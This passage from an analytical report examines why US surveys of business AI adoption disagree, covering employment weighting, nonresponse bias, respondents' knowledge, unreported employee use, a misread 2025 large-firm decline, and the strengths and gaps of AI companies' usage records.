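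The employment-weighted rate depends heavily on the 440 or so large firms that respond in each round. At October's rates, this gives it a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points per round, roughly four times that of the firm-weighted rate, so it is better to average several rounds when following it over time.

### Why the bureau's own figure is higher

In the AI supplement of winter 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. This 14-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap in the table, even though fewer firms used AI then than in the period the table covers.

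The size classes are probably too coarse. In Willison's figures, only about 30 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in February 2026. An average across size classes can't exceed the rate in the highest class, so no calculation like the one above could have produced 32 percent that winter. Weighting each firm by its own number of employees could produce that figure if the very largest firms use AI more than those with a few hundred employees, as they did in the 2018 ABS. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* notes that more than half of firms with over 5,000 employees in that survey used AI.

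The true employment-weighted rate in October 2026 was therefore probably above 34 percent. It was about 37 percent if the gap between it and the firm-weighted rate was still 14 points, or about 41 percent if the gap grew in proportion to the firm-weighted rate.

Older surveys show that the effect of weighting is not constant:

| Survey | Firm-weighted | Employment-weighted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
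| ABS, 2018 | just under 6% | just over 18% | about 3 |
| ABS, 2019 | 3.2% | 12.6% | about 4 |
| BTOS, February 2024 | 5.4% | about 9% | about 1.7 |
| AI supplement, winter 2025–26 | 18% | 32% | about 1.8 |

The 2018 figures come from McElheran and colleagues, and Yotzov and colleagues cite the pairs for 2019 and 2024. The surveys define AI differently, so the table's figures aren't fully comparable across years. But the drop in the ratio makes sense, because small businesses such as florists can now use chatbots, whereas in 2017 a firm usually needed specialists, data and money to use AI, which favored large companies.

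### How much of the gap is weighting

The Atlanta survey's 78 percent is weighted by employment, so the fair comparison is with the other survey's employment-weighted figure, 32 percent. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys, a little under a quarter.

Allen's Federal Reserve note calls differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis the biggest likely source of variation among the surveys. It attributes "a considerable share" of the gap between BTOS and the Atlanta survey to sample mix and firm size. On this calculation the share is a quarter, which is arguably considerable, but 46 points remain after both surveys are put on the same basis.

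The calculation can also start from the Atlanta survey. Allen reports in a footnote that if every firm in the sample counts equally, the rate is 69.4 percent instead of 78 percent. That still isn't a rate for American firms, because 27 percent of the firms in the sample have 250 or more employees. Suppose that all firms below that size share one rate of AI use and all larger firms share another. The two published averages are then consistent with rates of about 61 percent for the smaller firms and 91 percent for the larger ones. If the Atlanta survey were weighted to match the real population of firms, it would give about 61 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the size cutoff. If firms with 100 to 249 employees resemble the largest ones, the estimate falls to about 49 percent.

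| | Firm-weighted | Employment-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS, winter 2025–26 | 18% | 32% |
| Atlanta survey, November 2025 | about 49–61% (estimated) | 78% |

Measured from this end, weighting accounts for about 17 to 29 of the 60 points, which is closer to Allen's view. The surveys still differ by more than 30 points in either column.

Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the study of the supplement, thinks the numbers can be reconciled almost completely. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), Haltiwanger said that larger firms in AI-intensive sectors had adoption rates of 50 to 70 percent in the supplement. Haltiwanger added that when the team matched the size and industry mix of the Atlanta and Richmond Fed surveys, it got very similar results.

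The mix of firms in the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* doesn't fully explain its high AI adoption rate. Rates of 50 to 70 percent are found among large firms in sectors such as finance and information, but the survey's sample covers every sector except agriculture and government, and 38 percent of those who answered its AI questions were at firms with fewer than 50 employees. Applying October 2026 BTOS rates to the sample's mix of firm sizes gives about 31 percent, less than half the 69.4 percent that the sample reported almost a year earlier.

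Industry mix is unlikely to explain the gap either. Yotzov and colleagues compared the Atlanta sample's industries with the 2022 Economic Census, weighting by employment, and found a close match. Haltiwanger's team has access to the confidential BTOS answers and may have made a finer comparison than the interview describes. If so, publishing it would be useful because it would cover size and industry at the same time.

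### What is left to explain

The Atlanta survey's figure for large language models, 54 percent, allows a rough division of the other 46 points:

| Measure | Rate | Added points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS, each firm counted once | 18% | |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 |
| Atlanta survey, large language models only | 54% | 22 |
| Atlanta survey, any AI technology on its list | 78% | 24 |

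The last 24 points come from firms that use only other kinds of AI. They measure the effect of the list only if BTOS respondents think mainly of chatbots. Some respondents surely count machine learning too, since it was the first example on the bureau's form that winter. In that case, the list accounts for less than 24 points, and more than 22 points are unexplained.

The reference period may explain some of the difference between survey estimates, since a firm that uses AI once a month could answer "no" about the last two weeks but "yes" about current use. Differences in who fills in the form or which firms join the panel could explain the rest, but the available data aren't enough to separate these causes.

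Question wording can change a firm rate by a large amount. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes a difference between American and European surveys to wording. But the seven-point jump of November 2025 can't help explain the gap here, because the 18 percent already reflects the broader question. Under the old question, the gap would have been closer to 70 points.

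### Jobs at AI-using firms and workers who use AI

An employment-weighted rate should normally be higher than the share of workers who use AI, because it also counts their colleagues who don't. The two would be equal only if everyone at an AI-using firm used it and nobody elsewhere did.

"Nobody elsewhere" is the part that can fail. Let *E* be the employment-weighted rate, *p* the share of workers at AI-using firms who use AI, and *q* the share who use it at all other firms:

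Share of workers who use AI = (E × p) + ((1 − E) × q)

Some workers use AI at firms that report no AI use. In a perfect survey there might be almost no such workers. If a real survey has enough of them, more workers use AI than work for firms that report using it.

In the United States in late 2025, firms that reported using AI in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) employed 32 percent of workers, while about 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs. Even if everyone at the AI-using firms used it, 13 percent of workers at other firms would have to use it as well to reach 41 percent. If a more believable 60 percent of workers at the AI-using firms used it, the share at other firms would have to be 32 percent. That is a lot of unreported use, even allowing for differences in who the surveys cover.

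The supplement's separate question about employees doesn't remove the problem. Workers used AI for their tasks at 23 percent of firms, which had 41 percent of employees. That 41 percent matches the worker survey's figure only by coincidence. It counts everyone employed at firms where somebody uses AI for work tasks, so it would equal the share of workers using AI only if everybody at those firms used it. Haltiwanger expected a larger gap between what firms had adopted and what their workers did. He took the small gap to mean that employers know some of their staff use AI for tasks such as email, but it could also mean that employers don't know how many do.

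Bick and colleagues estimated that 45 percent of workers used AI in May 2026, up from 33 percent in August 2024. The Census Bureau's rate for firms with 250 or more employees was 37 percent in May 2026, so no weighting of its size classes could have produced the 45 percent figure for workers.

The Atlanta survey has a milder form of the same problem. If 54 percent of employees work at firms that use large language models and 41 percent of workers use generative AI, then about three-quarters of the staff at those firms must be using it, unless people at other firms use it too. Allen considers the gap between the two figures fairly narrow and thinks weighting accounts for a significant part of it. But three-quarters seems high for an average workplace, which suggests that even chief executives are unaware of some of their employees' AI use.

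### Businesses without employees

BTOS leaves out businesses that have no employees, such as a freelance translator or a one-person online shop. They don't affect an employment-weighted rate, since they employ nobody, but they could change a firm-weighted rate a lot. If there were four of them for every employer business, and 40 percent of them used AI, October's rate of 23 percent would become 37 percent for all businesses. If only 10 percent of them did, it would fall to 13 percent.

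The BTOS results alone are not enough to tell which is closer. Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine, which is weak evidence that people working alone may be keen users.

The omission probably matters more than it used to. According to the Richmond Fed interview, business formation surged again in 2025 and 2026, past its pandemic peak, and the increase was especially large among businesses unlikely to hire anyone. Haltiwanger's working hypothesis, still under investigation, is that founders can use AI for support work that once required staff. If that is right, BTOS leaves out the businesses to which AI matters most. For example, a consultant who uses AI instead of hiring an assistant stays out of the survey's population because the business has no employees.

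A survey of people can include the self-employed. The series by Bick and colleagues covers employed adults aged 18 to 64 in businesses of any size.

### Firms and establishments

An establishment is a single place of business, such as one shop or one factory. A firm may have thousands. If an economy has 99 firms with one site each and a supermarket chain with 101 sites, and only the chain uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 1 percent. The establishment rate is just over 50 percent if all the chain's sites use AI, and 0.5 percent if only its head office does.

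The estimate that 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants used AI in 2021 is hard to interpret, partly because it counts plants rather than firms. A manufacturer with ten plants can count ten times, while one that uses AI only for marketing at its headquarters might have no plant that uses it. McElheran and colleagues also report that adoption weighted by intensity was far lower than 22.8 percent, so many of the plants counted as users used little AI.

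### Which rate answers which question

People often mislabel these numbers. Yotzov and colleagues write that 78 percent of US firms use AI, although they explain in a note to their chart that the figure is employment-weighted. Their four-country average of 69 percent combines three employment-weighted rates with an unweighted one for Australia, so it is neither a share of firms nor a share of jobs. They also describe the 12.6 percent from the 2019 ABS as the share of workers who use AI, but it is the share who worked at firms that used it. The Economist made the same mistake in November 2025 when it called its employment-weighted estimate of 11 percent a share of "Americans using AI at work". The worker survey's figure that month was almost four times as high.

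The right rate depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Rate to use | Recent US figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many businesses have taken up AI? | Firm-weighted | 23% (October 2026) |
| How many employees work for a business that uses AI? | Employment-weighted | 32% in BTOS, 78% in the Atlanta survey (winter 2025–26) |
| How many people use generative AI in their jobs? | Share of workers | 45% (May 2026) |

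An agency that advises small businesses needs the firm-weighted rate, preferably for each size class. A labor ministry that wants to know how many people an employer's decisions about AI could affect needs the employment-weighted rate, but currently has to choose between two very different estimates of it. The share of workers who use AI is the most suitable of the three for planning training or estimating productivity, though it doesn't measure how much each person uses AI.

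## Who answers the survey and who does not

Each round, 200,000 businesses receive the BTOS, but only about 20,000 answer it. The published rate assumes that the other 180,000 use AI about as much as similar businesses that did answer.

Participation in the survey has fallen. In its first year, about 31 percent of the businesses contacted by email responded, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS One Year Performance Evaluation* (2023). This excludes businesses with no email address on file, which got a letter instead. For the whole sample, Bonney and colleagues reported an average response rate of about 16 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. Two years later it was around 10 percent. The two AI supplements went to samples of the same size, but the number of responses fell from about 164,500 to 117,000. Between the two supplements, the U.S. Census Bureau still predicted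 a response rate of at least 30 percent in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024).

Some nonrespondents probably never saw the survey. Only the first invitation can come by letter, so a business that ignores it and has no email address on file presumably hears nothing more that year. The Census Bureau also counts undelivered letters and emails as nonresponse unless it has evidence that the business has closed. The response rate among businesses that saw an invitation must therefore be higher than 10 percent, but businesses that never saw one are still missing from the results.

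Federal guidelines, quoted in *Measures of Nonresponse Bias for the Quarterly Financial Report*, call for a study of nonresponse bias whenever a survey's response rate is below 80 percent. The Quarterly Financial Report, a survey of company finances with a response rate of about 60 percent, has had several such studies. The bureau planned to start one for BTOS in the fall of 2023 but doesn't appear to have published any results.

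### How large the error could be

Let *r* be the response rate, *R* the share of respondents that use AI, and *N* the share of nonrespondents that use it. Then:

True rate = (r × R) + ((1 − r) × N)

Last winter the response rate (*r*) was about 10 percent, and the rate of AI use among respondents (*R*) was 18 percent. If 25 percent of nonrespondents used AI, the true overall rate was 0.1 × 18 plus 0.9 × 25, or 24.3 percent. The table shows how the overall rate changes with different rates of AI use among nonrespondents and with a higher response rate.

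| Nonrespondents using AI | True rate if 10% respond | True rate if 16% respond | True rate if 80% respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.8% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| 18% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| 36% | 34.2% | 33.1% | 21.6% |

Subtracting the true rate from the respondents' rate gives the bias:

Bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

The bias is 84 percent of the gap in AI use between respondents and nonrespondents when the response rate is 16 percent, and 90 percent of the gap when it is 10 percent. The fall in response therefore added little bias by itself. It matters much more if the businesses that stopped answering differed in their AI use from those that kept answering. If respondents and nonrespondents were equally likely to use AI in early 2024, and respondents are now three percentage points more likely to use it, then 2.7 points of the measured growth since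 then came from the change in who answers.

### What the weights can fix

The bureau's weights can correct only for differences in state, industry and size. Suppose two three-person accounting firms in Ohio receive the survey and only one replies, so the bureau counts its answer for both. If that firm replied because its owner likes trying things online, the owner may also like chatbots, and counting the answer twice could overstate AI use.

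Even the adjustment for state and industry is incomplete. The bureau adjusts for the two in separate steps because many combinations of state, industry and size would have fewer than ten respondents. It therefore can't correct for, say, software firms in Texas being unusually reluctant to answer. The largest size class starts at 20 employees, so a firm with 25 employees and one with 25,000 can get the same correction.

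Large firms answer more often. About 0.9 percent of US firms have 250 or more employees, and the bureau samples large and small businesses at the same rate, so a round should include about 1,800 such firms. About 440 answer, or roughly 24 percent, which is well over twice the average response rate.

Differences in response rates by firm size hardly affect the headline rate. Without a size adjustment, the error would be only half a point: applying the October 2026 adoption rates for each size class to the mix of firms that respond, instead of the mix in the economy, gives 23.7 percent instead of 23.2. The larger risk comes from traits that the bureau doesn't adjust for, such as an owner's interest in technology or how busy the staff are.

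### Which way the error probably runs

The most relevant official study is about the Small Business Pulse Survey, the pandemic survey that preceded BTOS. In *Small Business Pulse Survey Phases 1 through 4*, Gutentag and Caldwell (2022) found that establishments with larger payrolls were more likely to respond and that response differed by state and industry.

A worse problem was that the bureau surveyed only businesses whose email addresses it had, and these businesses were generally larger than the rest. Estimating the total payroll of all small businesses from that sample gave a figure about 2.75 times too high, and would have done so even if every business surveyed had replied. The weights did not correct this because the size adjustment matched respondents to the businesses with email addresses rather than to all small businesses.

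BTOS shouldn't have an error on that scale, since its sample comes from the full business register. But it too depends on email after the first contact, and businesses can only answer online. The businesses that answer are probably more comfortable with computers than those that don't, which would make the measured rate of AI use too high.

Dinlersoz and colleagues also warn that people who don't understand the language of a technology survey may not respond. These people are presumably less likely to use the technology, so their absence would raise the estimated adoption rate. The risk is smaller in BTOS because most of its questions are about ordinary business conditions, so few people would decide whether to respond based on their interest in AI.

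The survey could also miss heavy users of AI, because those that are growing fast may have no time for a voluntary government form. Nobody has published evidence on how many firms skip it for this reason.

The change of sample in July 2026 provides a rough test of whether businesses without an email address use AI much less than others. These businesses could answer in the new sample's first round because they had just received a letter. If they used AI much less, the measured rate of AI use should have dropped, but it barely changed. This is only weak evidence because few of the businesses that got letters may have replied.

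Nonresponse alone probably can't explain why the BTOS estimate is so much lower than private ones. If half of all businesses used AI last winter, nearly 54 percent of nonrespondents must have used it, three times the rate among respondents of similar size in the same industries. A difference of a few percentage points between respondents and nonrespondents, in either direction, is much more plausible.

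The bureau could measure the gap by telephoning a random sample of nonrespondents. A thousand answers would give their AI adoption rate with a standard error of about 1.3 points, small enough to detect a difference such as 18 versus 25 percent. The phone survey would still be informative even though some businesses would refuse to answer it too. A cheaper option would be to study the late answers that the bureau now discards, since businesses that respond late may resemble those that never respond.

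### Whether the respondent knows

Most of the survey's email addresses come from businesses' replies to other Census Bureau surveys. Bonney and colleagues explain that these are nearly always contacts for the whole company, and that companies were unwilling to provide a contact for each location. The BTOS email therefore probably goes to whoever usually deals with government forms, which may be why some people in the bureau's test interviews worked in accounts. The executive surveys try to avoid this problem by choosing senior managers.

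About 10 to 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. The share was about the same in the winter of 2023–24, when firms that gave this answer averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that didn't. This makes sense because an accountant at a company with several offices can't see what everyone is doing the way the owner of a three-person shop can.

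If a share *d* of businesses answers "do not know", leaving them out changes a rate of *p* to:

p / (1 − d)

Leaving out firms that were unsure about their AI use raises last winter's headline rate by only about two points, but it probably raises the employment-weighted rate by more because these firms tend to be large. In 2023–24, firms that didn't know whether they used AI or would use it in the next six months had almost 19 percent of all employees. If that share was the same last winter, leaving them out would raise the employment-weighted rate from 32 percent to about 40 percent.

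Studies of the ABS leave out "do not know" answers when calculating AI adoption rates, while BTOS includes them. The published rates of 3.2 percent in the 2019 ABS and 5.4 percent in BTOS in February 2024 are therefore not directly comparable. Without the "do not know" answers, the BTOS rate is 6.0 percent, nearly double the ABS rate.

Bonney and colleagues kept the "don't know" answers in partly because a firm that plans to use AI may not be sure whether it has started. But only about 3 percent of the firms that didn't know whether they used AI expected to be using it in six months, and 74 percent didn't know whether they would be. For most of these firms, the answer probably reflects what the respondent knew rather than how far the firm had got in adopting AI.

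A statistical agency can see the uncertainty in a "do not know", but it cannot tell a mistaken "no" from a correct one. Pulito and colleagues found that in Denmark, awareness of AI use at work was concentrated among managers and highly skilled workers, so the accuracy of a firm's answer may depend on which employee answers the survey.

### Use that the employer doesn't know about

Even a well-informed manager may not know that employees use chatbots through their own accounts. A German survey of nearly 10,000 employees, interviewed independently of their employers between July and December 2024, suggests how common such use could be. It found that 64 percent used AI tools at work, although only 20 percent did so frequently (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, 2026). Surveys of German businesses found that 10 to 25 percent of establishments used AI.

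The comparison exaggerates how much employers don't know. An establishment with 1,000 employees counts once in a business survey but 1,000 times in a survey of workers. The employee survey also asked separately about tools for text, speech, images, analysis and physical work such as robotics, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

Arntz and colleagues also asked whether the employer had introduced the AI tool that mattered most to the person's work. About a third of users, or about 21 percent of all employees, said yes. The remaining users, 43 percent of all employees, mainly used a tool that they had found themselves or that had reached them some other way. An employer that didn't introduce a tool may still know that employees use it, and may not object.

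The German survey can't show how often managers are wrong, because the figures for employers come from different surveys of different workplaces. The researchers drew their sample of employees from workplaces that had taken part in an employer survey in 2021, but that survey concentrated on investment during the pandemic, not AI. Only one in ten of the roughly 98,000 people sampled completed an interview, and people interested in technology may have been more willing to spend half an hour answering questions about it.

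In a filing, the US Census Bureau described informal use by workers as "believed to be more prevalent" than formal use by businesses. The bureau asked about both in its second AI supplement, but one person answered for the whole firm, so the survey could not detect use that employees kept to themselves.

Whether a survey should count such use depends partly on how it defines adoption. Suppose each employee independently has a 20 percent chance of using AI without telling anyone. There would be at least one secret user in 36 percent of two-person firms, 67 percent of five-person firms and almost 99 percent of twenty-person firms. If one secret user were enough to make a firm an adopter, nearly every firm with twenty or more employees would qualify, and the adoption rate would be a poor measure of business decisions. An official business survey can reasonably count only the use that a business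 knows about, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of how many workers use AI.

### The large-company decline of 2025

On September 7, 2025, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart of BTOS results by firm size. AI use among firms with 250 or more employees appeared to have fallen from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Slok wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies" (Fortune, 2025).

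ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* acknowledged that the decline was small and might be temporary, but took it as a sign of hesitation by large companies. It also quoted Arpit Gupta, a finance professor, who concluded from the chart that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered". Two months later, The Economist found a sharp fall at large firms in the same survey.

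The trend line for large companies rested on far fewer answers than readers might have thought. Apollo's text, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, called BTOS "a biweekly survey of 1.2 million firms", but that figure is the sample for a whole year and includes firms of every size.

Fortune also gave the wrong starting rate for large firms. Its figure for September 2023, 3.7 percent, was the rate for firms of all sizes, as the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) confirms. Its figures for small and medium-sized firms, 5.5 and 4.8 percent, match those Bonney and colleagues published for the winter of 2023–24, so they were probably about 18 months old.

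Only about 440 large firms answer each round, so the rate from a single round has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a two-point fall would be almost no evidence of a real decline. Averaging six rounds, with about 2,640 answers, reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. The difference between two such averages, from separate 12-week periods, has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

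Willison used six-round averages in an updated version of the chart. If Apollo's chart did the same, a two-point fall was a little over twice the standard error, more than chance usually produces in a single comparison. But the chart had seven lines, one for each size class. Even if nothing had changed in any of them, there was about a one in ten chance that at least one would show a fall that large. Comparing the end of a line with its highest point also makes a fall more likely.

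The true errors were probably larger than these simple calculations suggest, because the survey's weights add some variation. The bureau's methodology document has no table of errors by firm size, so the closest comparison is with the six rounds of the first AI supplement. For those rounds, Bonney and colleagues reported standard errors of no more than one point in every industry except company management, where they were 2.4 to 2.7 points. An error of 0.6 points for large firms is plausible by that standard, but a small group can have a much larger one. The bureau's own standard errors are also approximate, and can easily be a quarter too high or too low, because it calculates them from only ten groups.

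A change in the sample may also explain the drop. The bureau replaced its whole yearly sample on July 14, 2025, and the six-round average of AI use among large firms peaked that month. By late August, about half of the rounds in that average would have come from the new sample. To pull the average down by two points, those rounds would have had to be about four points lower than the ones they replaced. Large firms are unlikely to have given up AI that quickly, so the new sample may have contained large firms that reported less of it. Separate results for the last rounds of the old sample and the first rounds of the new one would help to show whether this happened.

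The chart could support the claim that large firms' reported use of AI "in producing goods or services" had stopped rising that summer and perhaps fallen. Slok's word "slowdown" was defensible, since Allen's Federal Reserve note also found that growth among firms of all sizes slowed in the second quarter of 2025. But 9.7 percent of all firms still reported using AI in early August, close to the highest rate so far. The chart did not show that companies were abandoning AI, and it did not measure use outside production or how much AI its users were buying.

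In May 2026 the Census Bureau reported that about 42 percent of businesses in the information sector expected to use AI within six months, and said that this was not significantly different from the figure six months earlier.

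## What AI companies' usage records add and leave out

About nine in ten businesses that receive the BTOS never answer it, but if one of them uses a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of that use. For each request, that company can log the time, the account, the model, the length of the question and answer, and a rough location based on the internet address. It also has the text, so it can work out the subject. These records don't require anyone at the business to fill in a form or guess how colleagues use AI.

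A survey every two weeks would blur much of the daily variation in AI companies' usage records. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now samples conversations every day (Anthropic 2026). It found that requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal matters made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50 percent on weekends.

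Usage records also measure how much people use AI, which the official surveys hardly attempt. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing whole tasks to AI agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI is not a typical workplace, but BTOS could not detect such a change at any firm that already reported using AI.

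### What the companies publish

The Anthropic Economic Index counts conversations, OpenAI's Signals series counts messages, and Microsoft's diffusion estimates count people, so their figures are no easier to compare with each other than those from the official surveys.

Until spring 2026, each edition of Anthropic's index relied on about one week of data. The March *Anthropic Economic Index report* covered February 5 to 12 and, according to the news site The Decoder, sampled one million conversations. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of use on Claude.ai, down from 24 percent three months earlier. The June edition introduced daily sampling and labeled what each conversation produced. When people used Claude's chat or Cowork tool for work, the most common product was a document or report, at 20 percent.

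Anthropic also publishes figures on requests that customers' own software sends directly to its models, which Anthropic (2026) describes as mostly business use.

OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) reports that the October release covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But the release includes only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". OpenAI publishes figures on organizations separately, in a series called Enterprise Signals.

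Microsoft's telemetry, the automatic reports it collects from software on people's computers, covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as its own Copilot. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent. The US rate was 31.3 percent, which ranked 21st.

### Microsoft's county estimates

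In May 2026, Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* gave AI adoption rates for every US state and county and presented them as the first such review. No official survey offers rates for areas as small as counties, and Microsoft's telemetry alone couldn't provide them either, because many counties have too few users.

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, explain how they filled the gaps. They take users with at least 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, which filters out bots and passing visitors, and calculate the share in each county who use a major AI service. Then they fit a model to these noisy readings:

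logit(county rate) = national baseline + age mix and urban type + state effect + neighbor effect + noise

Modeling the logit of a rate *p*, which is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. In counties with many users, the estimate stays close to the raw rate. Harding County, New Mexico, has only 635 people, so its estimate comes almost entirely from neighboring counties, the age of its population and its rural classification.

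Misra and colleagues then replaced 268 of the 3,143 county estimates with simpler ones, mostly in small counties where locations or user numbers looked unreliable. They also adjusted for access to computers, phones and broadband, because most of the telemetry comes from desktops and laptops. Finally, they scaled all the rates so that the national average matched Microsoft's existing estimate of about 31 percent, which means the county figures can't be used to check that estimate.

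The rate was 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties, 21.8 percent in counties with smaller towns and 16.2 percent in rural counties. College towns had the highest rates. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives 73.2 percent for Williamsburg, Virginia, where people aged 18 to 24 make up 36.2 percent of residents, so the figure is weak evidence about Williamsburg's employers.

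Some of the pattern comes from the method. If a rural county has little data, the model predicts low use partly because the county is rural, and the adjustment for poor internet access can lower the estimate further. Misra and colleagues tested the model by leaving out each state in turn and predicting use in its larger counties from the rest of the country. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by an average of two percentage points. But both sets of estimates went through the same adjustments, so the test shows that the model is consistent, not that it is accurate. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that no independent county data exist to check it against.

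### Sorting conversations without reading them

AI companies use language models to classify conversations, because people couldn't read a million of them and most users wouldn't want anyone to. In OpenAI's September 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, software removed identifying details from about 1.1 million conversations, and language models then labeled each one by topic, purpose and whether it concerned work. The researchers saw only the labels, according to HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School center. Anthropic's January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes a similar method, in which Claude answers set questions about anonymized transcripts. OpenAI publishes regional detail only where there are enough users to protect privacy.

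The labels can be wrong in ways that a larger sample won't fix. Bick and colleagues compared three companies' data with the Real-Time Population Survey, which models its job questions on the government's household survey. All four sources used the same list of 332 O*NET work activities.

| Source | Most common activity | Its share of AI use | Share of the ten most common | Correlation with worker survey |
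| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Editing written material | 15.1% | 53.0% | 0.11 |
| Anthropic | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 46.0% | 0.34 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Gathering information | 23.2% | 60.8% | 0.10 |
| Worker survey | Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 22.2% | |

The companies' figures also correlate only weakly with one another, from 0.08 to 0.38. Bick and colleagues blame much of this on missing context. If an economics professor asks ChatGPT to analyze data for a research project, the matching O*NET activity for the professor's occupation is researching a topic in one's field. A model given only the request will probably label it as data analysis, which O*NET doesn't list for that occupation. Requests from all kinds of jobs therefore end up under generic labels such as "editing", though only 2.4 percent of US workers are in occupations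 for which O*NET lists editing.

The survey isn't necessarily more accurate than the companies' records. It offers each worker a list of ten activities tied to their occupation, and for most people who edit with AI, the list doesn't include editing. Earlier rounds asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common, as it is in OpenAI's data. Sorting the activities into nine broad groups raises the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.94, but raises their correlations with the survey only to 0.58 and 0.56. The data also come from different times, since the Anthropic figures are from March 2025.

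The labels are least reliable for identifying who uses AI. Managers made up 23 percent of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Managers presumably use Claude for other things, such as writing. TechInformed reports that OpenAI similarly found people using ChatGPT for work outside their job roles. An economist who inferred occupations from tasks would count a manager who writes code as a programmer.

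Even with perfect labels, a task's share of conversations isn't the share of people who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues break the number of chats about a task *t* into three parts:

Chats = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

As in the productivity formula, ω is the task's share of all work and *a* is its adoption rate. The new term, *n*, is the number of messages needed each time someone uses AI for the task. Suppose 100 people each write a report, another 100 each write a piece of code, and half of each group uses AI. If a report takes two messages and a piece of code takes ten, coding makes up 83 percent of the messages even though the adoption rate is the same for both tasks.

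AI companies' usage records are also hard to compare because OpenAI labels each message separately, while Anthropic labels the whole conversation. Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post or article in Claude's chat or Cowork typically went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the typical session that produced one had a single human prompt. Counting messages would make it look as if the first group used AI 13 times as much, although both groups produced the same kind of work.

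### Who is missing from the records

Each company's records cover only its own customers, who may be unusual. About 30 percent of the people in Anthropic's linked survey worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent were women. Anthropic contacted a random sample of Claude users, but some didn't reply, and it excluded infrequent users. Still, computing accounts for about as large a share of Claude usage as it does of the survey.

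Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with firms. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the US used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. Some of them had no business yet, and others shared one with a partner who also used ChatGPT. Many probably had no employees, which would put them outside BTOS. Without knowing who these people are, no one can convert the estimate into a number of employer businesses.

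When staff use personal accounts, OpenAI can label their messages as work-related, but the label doesn't identify their employer. Counts of AI use by employer could therefore miss a large share of it. In the German employee survey, about two-thirds of AI users relied mainly on a tool that their employer hadn't introduced.

Other requests reach an AI company through another company's software. Suppose a dental practice buys a booking system that uses Claude to answer patients. Anthropic's customer is the software maker, so one account could represent thousands of practices. If the software maker buys access to Claude through a cloud provider, the requests are missing from the index, because Anthropic counts only those that come to it directly.

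No company's logs contain the people who don't use its products, so the logs can't supply an adoption rate on their own. Bick and colleagues show what this means for estimates of productivity. If each task needs the same number of chats:

Productivity gain = A × Σ (cₜ × gₜ)

Here *c* is the task's share of chats, *g* is again the gain from using AI for that task, and *A* is the share of all work that AI assists. If the average gain is 20 percent and AI assists 5 percent of all work, the economy gains 1 percent. If AI assists 25 percent, the economy gains 5 percent. The chat shares could be identical in both cases, so *A* has to come from a survey.

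Companies also choose what to release. Bick and colleagues left Google out of their comparison because its task-level data on Gemini aren't public. Outside researchers often depend on the companies for access, and two academics co-wrote *The Shift to Agentic AI* as paid contractors for OpenAI. Other researchers can't easily repeat that paper's analysis, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

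A company's choice of which products to count can also distort a trend unintentionally. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI, and that other organizations were moving in the same direction. Signals' data on individual users exclude Codex, so if those users make the same switch, recorded work use could fall even as they hand more of their work to AI.

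### Why customer lists have to be matched

Suppose one AI vendor serves 20 percent of all firms and another serves 15 percent. The share of firms that use at least one of them is:

Total = 20% + 15% − share that uses both

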